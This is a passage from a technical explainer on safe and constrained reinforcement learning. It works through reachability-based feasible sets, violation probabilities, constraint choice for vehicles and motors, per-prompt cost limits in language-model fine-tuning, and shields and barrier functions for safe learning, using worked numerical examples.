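The feasible set can also grow. Suppose the first policy always brakes at 2.5 m/s², so that at 20 m/s its feasible set begins 80 m from the obstacle. A car at 60 m is outside this set, and the new policy brakes fully there because that reduces the violation most. When the car is 40 m from the obstacle, it has slowed to about 14 m/s, and braking at 2.5 m/s² is now enough. The car has therefore entered the old feasible set, and the rule keeps it there. The new policy's feasible set thus includes the starting state at 60 m, along with every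 other state at 20 m/s that is at least 40 m from the obstacle.

In this example, one round finds the largest feasible set because full braking, the best emergency action, also has the best value under the old policy. In general, a worse action may have the best value under the old policy outside the set, and the algorithm then needs more rounds. When the values are learned, the argument that the set never shrinks also depends on how accurate they are. If the estimated set wrongly includes a state, the rule permits actions that lead to it.

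### When the outcome is random

The reachability equation assumes that each action leads to one known next state. The earlier example of a road that is slippery in 5% of runs shows what goes wrong without this assumption. On a dry road the car stops 8 m short of the obstacle, so V_h is −8. On a slippery road it needs 2 m more than it has, so V_h is 2. If the agent averages these values, it gets

0.95 × (−8) + 0.05 × 2 = −7.5

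This looks comfortably safe even though one run in twenty ends in a collision, because the large margin on dry roads offsets the collisions on slippery ones.

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that RCRL is limited to deterministic environments and policies. Instead of the size of the worst violation, they learn the probability φ(s) that the agent will ever violate the constraint from s onward:

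φ(s) = max( 1 if s is unsafe and 0 otherwise, E[ φ(s′) ] )

The probability φ is 1 if s is already unsafe. Otherwise, it is the average of φ over the possible next states. In the road example, φ is 1 after the car discovers ice and 0 if it finds the road dry, so φ is 0.05 just before it brakes. The average is now meaningful because a run on a dry road contributes 0, however large its margin.

For costs of 0 or 1, this is the target that Recovery RL uses, but without discounting. It has the same weakness as the undiscounted equation for V_h, because setting φ to 1 everywhere satisfies it. An algorithm therefore needs discounting or another way to correct estimates that are too high.

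Ganai and colleagues use φ* to balance reward and safety, where φ* is the violation probability under the safest policy. In a deterministic environment, φ* is 0 or 1, and their objective is to maximise the average over starting states of

(1 − φ*(s))V(s) − φ*(s)V_c(s)

subject to V_c(s) = 0 for every feasible start. V_c is the expected discounted cost from s, which in this paper depends on how severe each violation is. In a random environment, φ* can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the emphasis can shift gradually from reward to safety as the unavoidable risk rises.

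The safest policy is defined here as the one with the lowest V_c, which may not be the one with the lowest probability of a violation. Suppose the agent can either scrape a wall for certain, at a cost of 0.01, or take a 10% risk of a crash that costs 1. The scrape has the lower expected cost, so φ* is 1, even though risking the crash avoids any violation in 90% of runs.

Ganai and colleagues also object to minimising the worst violation outside the feasible set, since this may leave the agent in danger when it could escape. Suppose a robot is in a forbidden area where h = 1. It can stay there forever, or reach safety by spending five steps in a worse part where h = 3. Staying has the lower worst violation, so RCRL trains the robot to stay. With γ = 0.99, the discounted total cost is 100 for staying and 14.7 for leaving, so a method that minimises V_c trains it to leave.

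They prove that, in a deterministic environment, their best policy returns to the feasible set whenever some policy can, provided γ is close enough to 1. With γ = 0.9, which is too low in the robot example, staying outside the set costs 10 and returning costs 12.3, so the robot stays outside.

Minimising V_c also gives the agent more to learn from, because V_c falls when a policy shortens a violation or removes a minor one, while V_h changes only if the worst moment improves. Ganai and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots from Safety Gym, PyBullet and MuJoCo, and report better reward and safety than earlier methods, with few or no violations. These 2023 results are a historical baseline.

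### Random policies and several safe routes

A policy can also choose its actions at random in a deterministic environment. A strict definition then counts a state as feasible only if the agent stays in the safe set with probability 1. When there are finitely many actions, a worst-case version of the reachability equation identifies these states:

V_h(s) = max( h(s), largest V_h(s′) over all actions the policy may take )

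A driver who brakes in time with 99% probability and accelerates otherwise is therefore infeasible near an obstacle. The definition avoids the averaging problem, but it would be too strict for an environment with unavoidable random risks, where possibly no state would qualify.

Random policies are useful when several different actions are safe. For example, an agent facing an obstacle may be able to pass on the left or the right but not go straight ahead. Many algorithms use a Gaussian policy, which chooses an average action and adds random variation around it. If the policy covers both routes, its average action points at the obstacle, and if it narrows to one route early, the agent may miss a better one.

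*Safe Score Matching*, from September 2026, replaces the Gaussian policy with a diffusion policy, which starts with a random action and refines it in several steps. The policy can therefore produce separate groups of actions, such as some to the left and some to the right. The method learns an estimate of future reward, Q, and uses the discounted reachability equation to learn an estimate of the worst future violation, Q_h. In a feasible state, the training target gives each action with Q_h ≤ 0 a probability proportional to exp(αQ), and every other action a probability of 0. In an infeasible state, each action's probability is proportional to exp(−βQ_h). α and β set how strongly the policy favours the best actions.

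For example, suppose α = 1 and the agent can choose among three directions:

| Direction | Q | Q_h | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 | −1 | 73% |
| Straight | 6 | 2 | 0% |
| Right | 4 | −1 | 27% |

Going straight has the highest expected reward, but the safety estimate rules it out. In an infeasible state, every action has a nonzero probability. With β = 1 and two actions whose worst violations are 1 and 3, the target assigns the worse one a probability of 12%. A larger β lowers this probability.

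If Q_h were exact, a policy restricted to the permitted actions would never leave the feasible set. The learned Q_h is only approximate, so the paper tests safety empirically. These tests include two quadrotor tasks and an F-16 aircraft that must stabilise while avoiding unsafe states. On each, the method had the best or nearly the best task performance and seldom misclassified unsafe states as safe. The primal-dual method in the comparison allowed more unsafe behaviour, and the other reachability methods tended to be more conservative. On two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with speed limits, *Safe Score Matching* had the lowest cost and competitive reward. In another demonstration, a quadrotor starting from nearly the same position passed the obstacles sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right.

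The method still assumes that each action has a single outcome. Its safety estimate therefore cannot represent a road that may or may not be slippery, even though its diffusion policy can represent several safe routes around an obstacle.

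## Choosing a constraint for a control problem

The right constraint depends on whether harm adds up over time, how soon an action takes effect, how much the outcome depends on chance, and whether the system can start in a state from which no policy can satisfy it. The designer also has to decide whether the constraint must hold while the agent is learning, which is a much harder requirement.

### Whether harm adds up

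An episodic constraint suits harm that matters only in total. A factory pays for the electricity its robots use over a month, so a cheap hour can offset an expensive one. Wear often adds up in the same way, because each heavy load uses up part of a gearbox's life whenever it comes. Agnihotri and colleagues allow separate budgets, so energy and wear can each have one. These budgets should normally be undiscounted, because a kilowatt-hour costs the same whenever the robots use it.

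Energy needs a different constraint if running out is the failure. A drone crashes if its battery dies in mid-air, and saving energy on the next flight does not undo the crash. Suppose the drone needs 15% charge to fly home. At 20% it can still return, but at 14% it can't, even though it is flying normally. The same distinction separates a car that can still stop from one that can't, so the drone needs a state-wise constraint with the remaining charge as part of the state.

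When a single violation is a failure, as with a collision or a dropped glass, an episodic budget amounts to a tolerated failure rate. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the damage each failure does. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of Mars rovers, which NASA's engineers want to be safe at least with high probability, because one violation may end the mission. In finance, the harm may instead come from widely varying results. In their survey, Wachi and colleagues mention a constraint on the variance of the return for this purpose.

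### How soon an action takes effect

An instantaneous constraint suits quantities that the action sets directly, such as a motor's torque or the voltage an inverter applies to it. The designer can cap the command, so the agent does not need to learn to stay within the limit.

A limit on the temperature of the motor's magnets needs a state-wise constraint, and the state has to include the temperature of the windings. Torque heats the windings first, and they pass heat on to the magnets, so the magnets can keep getting hotter after the torque has dropped. By the time a one-step check predicts a violation, it may be too late to prevent it.

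The survey by Zhao and colleagues classifies collision avoidance in driving as an instantaneous constraint because its cost depends only on the current state. But the car has to brake well before any cost appears, so a limit on the future cost from each state is a better guide for a learning agent.

The length of the delay also affects the choice of discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, Q_c reveals a certain violation up to 229 steps ahead. That is 23 s for a car that acts every 0.1 s, but only 0.23 s for a motor controller that acts every millisecond. To detect overheating a minute ahead, the motor controller would need a γ of at least 0.99996. Errors in the recursion for Q_c could then grow by a factor of about 25,000, compared with 100 for γ = 0.99. A separate supervisor that adjusts the torque cap once a second may be a better solution, because a minute is only 60 of its steps.

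### Chance and unavoidable violations

If every action carries some risk of a violation, no policy can meet a limit that must hold with certainty. A hard limit is possible when the disturbances have a known bound. For example, a drone that never meets gusts above 10 m/s can stay far enough from buildings that even the strongest gust won't push it into one. Without such a bound, the designer has to choose how much risk of a violation to tolerate.

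The tolerance can apply to the whole run, as in a joint chance constraint, or to each state. A limit for the whole run suits an operator who counts accidents per trip, but it does not specify what the agent should do once a run has started to go wrong. In the earlier example of a road that is slippery in 5% of runs, a 5% tolerance per run permits the collisions on ice, while a limit on Q_c at every visited state does not.

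Some runs begin in a state from which no policy can satisfy the constraint, as when a pedestrian steps out just ahead of a car. The designer then has to specify which outcome is least bad. The agent should minimise the worst violation if the harm comes from a single impact, and the total violation if the harm continues for as long as the violation lasts, as it does when a robot stands in a radioactive area.

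The following table applies these considerations to several control problems:

| Requirement | What determines the harm | Suitable constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bill, gradual wear | The total over the run | Episodic, usually undiscounted |
| Battery charge in flight | Whether the drone can still reach a charger | State-wise, with charge in the state |
| Torque or voltage set by the action | Each command | Instantaneous, as a cap on the action |
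| Magnet temperature | The heat still on its way | State-wise, with winding temperature in the state |
| Collision with a fixed obstacle on a dry road | Whether the car can still stop | State-wise, on the worst future violation |
| Collision in unpredictable traffic | The chance of a collision from here on | State-wise, on expected future cost or the probability of a violation |

### Two constraints on one vehicle

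Many machines need more than one constraint. Suppose an electric bus can brake at up to 2 m/s² with its motor alone, which causes no wear. Its friction brakes raise this to 5 m/s² but wear down. At 20 m/s, the bus needs 100 m to stop with the motor and 40 m with both. The operator wants an average of at most three hard stops a day, and no collisions:

maximise J(π) subject to E[ hard stops per day ] ≤ 3 and V_h(s) ≤ 0 at every feasible starting state

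A Lagrangian method could learn a single number λ for wear and a function λ(s) for collisions.

Combining collisions and hard stops into one cost would let a policy have collisions if it made fewer hard stops. If the limit were three hard stops a day and a collision counted as 100, a policy that made one hard stop a day could also have a collision every 50 days. The operator could give collisions more weight, but any finite weight would still allow some.

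The constraints also affect each other. Suppose an obstacle appears 60 m ahead four times a day. At 20 m/s, the bus has to brake hard each time to avoid a collision, which exceeds the wear budget. Braking gently would save the brakes but cause a collision. Driving these streets at 15 m/s, which neither constraint requires by itself, satisfies both because the motor alone can then stop the bus in about 56 m.

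It also matters whether the wear budget holds on average or with certainty. With an average budget, the bus can always brake hard in an emergency and make up for it on another day. If three hard stops were an absolute maximum, the bus would have to slow to 15 m/s after the third, because at 20 m/s the next obstacle at 60 m would leave it with no permitted action. The state would therefore have to include the number of hard stops left. If an obstacle appeared so close that slowing to 15 m/s was not enough, the two constraints would conflict, and the problem as written does not rank them. An operator would presumably let the bus exceed the wear budget, and should say so in the specification.

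### The price of a stricter limit

The survey by Wachi and colleagues notes that a constraint that must hold with certainty usually makes the agent safer but lowers its reward. It gives no figures, because the price depends on the task. The earlier example of a blind crossing shows how steep it can be. Driving past at u m/s earns 0.1u and has an expected future cost of 0.001u², so the best speed under a limit of δ is √(δ/0.001):

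| Limit δ | Best speed (m/s) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each tenfold reduction in risk removes about two thirds of the remaining reward, and the vehicle can eliminate the risk only by not driving past. In a task without randomness, such as braking for a fixed obstacle on a dry road, tightening a limit that already excludes every collision doesn't reduce the reward.

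Some of the reward lost under a strict constraint is due to the agent's uncertainty. If the road might be icy and allow braking at only 1 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s has to stay 200 m from every obstacle to be certain of stopping. If it can measure the grip of its tyres, it needs only 40 m on a dry road. A designer can therefore recover some reward by adding a better sensor instead of relaxing the constraint.

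Zhao and colleagues explain in their survey that enforcing a limit throughout training also confines the agent to a smaller set of states, while methods that need to be safe only at the end of training can learn from unsafe states as well. Layers that correct actions also distort the reward signal, which makes it harder for the underlying policy to improve.

Software support also differs between constraints. According to Wachi and colleagues, the widely used open-source libraries in 2024 mostly offered algorithms for limits on total cost, either on average or with certainty. A designer who needed another constraint had to write more of the code.

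### Averages over prompts in language models

A limit on average cost can be met even when some runs are unsafe. Fine-tuning a language model illustrates this, although it is not a control problem in the usual sense. A prompt corresponds to a starting state and a complete response to a run. A cost model trained on human judgements scores each response, and a score above 0 counts as harmful. Ideally, every possible response would score at most 0. But *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that this is hard to enforce with neural networks, so many earlier methods limit only the average score.

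Unlike the costs in the control problems above, these scores can be negative, so very harmless answers can offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". If a model's answers to two prompts score −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though its second answer is harmful. In one of the paper's experiments, the initial model had an average score below the limit, but nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer.

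Their remedy is to replace each score C with max(C, 0) and require the average of these values to be 0. In the example, the average is now 2.5, so the model fails. The values can no longer cancel out, so the requirement amounts to a limit on every response to the training prompts. In training, the algorithm maximises reward alone on safe answers and adds a cost penalty on unsafe ones. This reduced the number of unsafe answers, including for the model that already met the average limit. However, the method can be only as reliable as the cost model, because a harmful answer that the cost model misses adds no penalty.

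*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) gives each training example its own multiplier. It requires the probability of a refusal to be above one threshold for every harmful prompt and below another for every harmless one. Because the training set is finite, the algorithm can store one multiplier per example and does not need a multiplier network. The method uses supervised training on fixed examples, not reinforcement learning.

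Some training examples may be mislabelled, or have constraints that cannot be satisfied together with the rest, much like infeasible states in a control problem. Hounie and colleagues therefore allow each limit to rise by an amount u, with a penalty of βu². If tightening a limit by one unit would worsen the main objective by λ, the best relaxation is u = λ/(2β). With λ = 4, this is 0.2 for β = 10 and 0.02 for β = 100, so a larger β enforces the limits more strictly. In tests on small language models, the method reduced the largest violations and mostly preserved performance. Its constraints apply only to the training examples, so they do not guarantee safe answers to new prompts.

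*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other methods that replace a constraint on average cost without limiting each prompt separately. One requires high statistical confidence in safety, and the other constrains the whole distribution of costs.

### Why a learner cannot be safe without prior knowledge

Most methods in the previous sections are designed only to make the final policy safe. This is enough if training takes place in a simulator, or if the agent is unlikely to do much harm before it becomes skilled. On a real machine, the limit may have to hold from the first step of training.

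A learner with no prior knowledge can't guarantee that its first action is safe. Suppose an agent has to pull one of two identical levers, one of which starts a fire. Consider two environments that differ only in which lever is dangerous. Before its first action, the agent has the same information in both, so it pulls the left lever with the same probability p in each. It therefore starts a fire with probability p in one environment and 1 − p in the other, and at least one of these is 50% or more. A better algorithm doesn't help, because the agent can only learn which lever is dangerous by pulling one.

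Doing nothing avoids the problem only if the agent already knows that doing nothing is safe. It is usually safe for a robot standing in a workshop, but not for an aircraft in flight or a car on a railway crossing.

The argument shows that any guarantee of safety during learning must rest on information the agent has before it starts. This information need not be a complete model of the environment, but it must rule out one of the two possibilities. For example, the designer may know that a particular lever is safe. Without such information, an agent may still avoid harm by pulling the safe lever by luck.

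### How few violations are possible

If violations are unavoidable, a learner can still try to keep them few. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, prove bounds on their total. Each state has an unknown cost c(s) between 0 and 1, of which the agent gets a noisy measurement when it visits the state. The total violation over training is the sum, over every step of every run, of

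max( c(s) − τ, 0 )

where τ is the threshold for a safe state. Safe steps add 0, so they cannot offset unsafe ones. Suppose a run has four steps with costs of 1, 0, 0 and 0. It stays within a budget of 1, which is an average of 0.25 per step. But with τ = 0.25, its step-wise violation is 0.75.

The algorithm, SUCBVI, also has to avoid states that are safe now but may lead to unsafe ones. Before each run it takes the following steps:

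1. It estimates the cost of every state and subtracts an allowance for uncertainty, so a state counts as safe until there is enough evidence that it is not.
2. It works backward from the last step and marks a state as potentially unsafe if every action there has, in past runs, led to at least one unsafe or potentially unsafe state.
3. In every other state it excludes the actions known to lead to marked states, and chooses the remaining action with the highest estimated reward.

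The algorithm learns which states each action can lead to, so it is not model-free. It is also optimistic about states it has not visited, because treating every unknown state as dangerous would leave it with no permitted action at the start. The analysis assumes that at least one policy can avoid all unsafe states from the starting state.

For S states and T steps of training, the total violation grows no faster than about √(ST), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A rough calculation shows where this comes from. If a state's cost exceeds the threshold by g, the agent needs about 1/g² noisy measurements to be sure of it. Each visit adds g to the total, so the state contributes about 1/g before the agent learns to avoid it. All S states together contribute about S/g, but the total over T steps cannot exceed gT. Both limits equal √(ST) when g = √(S/T).

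With S = 100 states and T = 1 million steps, √(ST) is 10,000, or an average of 0.01 per step. After 100 million steps, the total is 100,000 but the average is 0.001. The agent therefore violates the limit less and less often, although the total may keep growing. Xiong and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can make the total grow more slowly in the worst case.

The total stops growing if the cost of every unsafe state is above the threshold by at least a fixed gap g. The bound is then about

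S/g + S²AH²

where A is the number of actions and H the number of steps in a run. The second term plausibly reflects the need to discover where actions lead. There are S²AH combinations of state, action, next state and step, and each discovery may spoil a run of H steps. For 100 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, this term is already a billion. Actual violations may be far fewer, but a bound of this size would not reassure anyone who wanted to train a real car.

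### Knowledge that makes safe learning possible

Methods that guarantee safety during learning start with some information about the system that a model-free learner would otherwise lack. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues find a consistent trade-off in which methods that assume more about the system give stronger guarantees but apply to fewer systems.

One option is to start from a policy known to be safe in a small region and expand that region gradually. Zhao and colleagues describe a 2017 method by Berkenkamp and colleagues that does this for a simulated inverted pendulum. It explores where its model of the pendulum's motion is most uncertain, but only within the region from which the current policy can recover. Each measurement improves the model, which lets the method enlarge the region. The pendulum never fell during training. The method needs a function that describes the safe region,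 and a suitable one is hard to find for more complicated systems.

A robot can expand its safe region only if measurements in one place provide information about others. Suppose we know that the robot's cost changes by at most 0.02 per m/s of speed and must not exceed 0.1. At 10 m/s it measures a cost of 0.04, so the cost at 13 m/s can be at most 0.1, and the robot can safely try that speed. If it measures 0.06 there, it can go up to 15 m/s. It can continue until the measured cost is so close to the limit that no worthwhile increase is certain to be safe.

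A Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, applies the same idea without a fixed bound on the rate of change. It predicts values at untried points from nearby measurements, and its predictions become less certain as those measurements get further away. MASE, the algorithm by Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, can use a Gaussian process to estimate cost and uncertainty.

The approach depends on how smooth the cost is. If the cost is 0 right up to a wall and 1 at the wall, nearby measurements don't show that the wall is close, so a prediction a centimetre away may be wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is low. Distance to the wall is a much better measure, as it was for the Safety Layer. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that if the cost has no regularity, the agent can't infer whether an untried action is safe.

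Smoothness also does not prevent the agent from reaching a safe state with no way out. An earlier method, SafeExpOpt-MDP, therefore lets an agent enter a new state only if it is safe under the worst plausible prediction error, reachable in one step from a safe state, and allows a return to a safe state. To check the last condition, the agent must know where its actions lead, and Xiong and colleagues point out that the method assumes known, deterministic transitions. The method may suit a rover that can predict its own movement but has to learn which slopes are too steep, but it does not suit an agent that still has to learn how its brakes work.

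#### Barrier functions

A controller with a control barrier function replaces any action that would move the system toward unsafe states too fast with the nearest action that would not. If the designer has verified that such an action exists at every state within the safety boundary, the agent can stay within that boundary from the first step of learning.

This verification requires knowledge of the dynamics. One method that Zhao and colleagues describe assumes a known approximate model and uses a Gaussian process to represent the differences between that model and the real dynamics. Another needs only the machine's physical limits and a simulator that can test an action before the machine carries it out. A third learns the dynamics from recorded data, but the recordings must cover the state space in a grid. With 20 values for each variable, a system with two variables needs 400 points, and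 one with six needs 64 million, so this works only for small systems.

#### Recovery controllers and shielding

A shield checks each action that the learner proposes and hands control to a trusted backup controller when necessary. Recovery RL works similarly but learns its backup from data, so it cannot guarantee that the backup will work. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead assumes that a safe backup controller already exists and that the designer knows an invariant set, a set of safe states that the system never leaves under the backup controller. For the braking car, the backup could be full braking, and the invariant set could be every state in which the car is stopped short of the obstacle.

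At each step, a Gaussian process predicts what will happen if the learner's action is followed by up to N steps of the backup controller. The learner may act only if, with probability at least 1 − εₜ, the system stays safe throughout and reaches the invariant set. Otherwise the backup controller acts. By the union bound, if the run starts in the invariant set and the tolerances εₜ add up to ε, the probability of any violation during the run is at most ε.

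The shield lets the learner leave the invariant set as long as it can get back. With a precise model of the brakes, the car can coast at 20 m/s until it is 40 m from the obstacle. Early in training, the model may give only a lower bound of 4 m/s² on the car's braking, so the shield takes over at 50 m. As the model improves, the learner can keep control for up to another 10 m.

The number of backup steps N also affects how much the shield restricts the learner and how long each check takes, though it does not affect the proof. With steps of 0.1 s, full braking from 20 m/s takes 40 steps. If N were 20, the shield could verify a stop only from about 10 m/s, and it would keep the car near or below that speed even on an empty road.

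Goodall and Belardinelli report no violations on a set of continuous-control tasks and higher rewards than the other safe methods they tested. Their guarantee holds regardless of how the learner's policy works, which is a considerable advantage when that policy is a neural network, but it depends on the backup controller, the invariant set, smooth dynamics, disturbances with a known bound, and a Gaussian process with correct uncertainty estimates. Training is also model-based, because the learner improves its policy on trajectories sampled from the Gaussian process.

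#### Recorded data and written rules

An agent can also avoid violations in training by learning from recorded data instead of acting. However, if the data contain no violations, they do not show which states lead to one. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* gives the example of a robot whose supervisor stops it whenever it is about to hit an obstacle. The last recorded states are safe, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. A learner that treats all recorded states as equally safe may try to reach these too.

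The paper's method, PROCO, obtains the missing information from a written description of the safety rule. A language model turns the description into a deliberately overcautious cost function that also flags states close to the unsafe ones. If up to 100 recorded violations are available, the cost function has to flag all of them and an acceptable share of the safe states. A learned model of the dynamics then simulates runs that end in violations, so that the learner can identify safe states from which a violation is unavoidable. The paper reports an improvement of more than 400% in safety performance on data without violations, but such data can't reveal a danger that the cost function has missed.

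#### Smooth intervention on a physical system

Switching abruptly to a backup controller can interfere with learning. When a shield overrides the learner, many proposals lead to the same executed action, so the outcome does not show which of them was better. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore mixes the learner's action with a safe one, giving the safe action more weight as the risk rises. For example, if the learner proposes braking at 1 m/s² and the safe action is braking at 5 m/s² with a weight of 0.25, the car brakes at 2 m/s². Mixing also reduces the random variation that the learner uses to explore. At this weight, the variance falls to 56% of the original.

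The weight on the safe action is set by a limit that is state-wise in yet another sense. At each state, the probability that the executed action leaves too small a safety margin must be at most a chosen tolerance. Suppose the learner's actions leave an average margin of 1 above the required minimum, with a standard deviation of 1, and the safe action leaves a margin of 3 above the minimum. For a tolerance of 5%, the average must be at least 1.64 standard deviations above the minimum. A weight of 0.18 on the safe action is just enough, because it raises the average margin to about 1.35 and lowers the standard deviation to 0.82. This calculation assumes that the margin changes linearly between the two actions, which may not be true. For example, if a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, mixing the two directions may steer it into the obstacle.

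In simulated tasks, the method was about as safe as standard safety filters, learned steadily and matched or exceeded the task performance of other safe learning methods. Cao and colleagues also used it to train a controller on a physical cart-pole, in which a moving cart balances a pole. The experiment shows that safe learning on real hardware is possible, but a cart-pole has only four main state variables, and engineers have long known how to design a safe controller for it.
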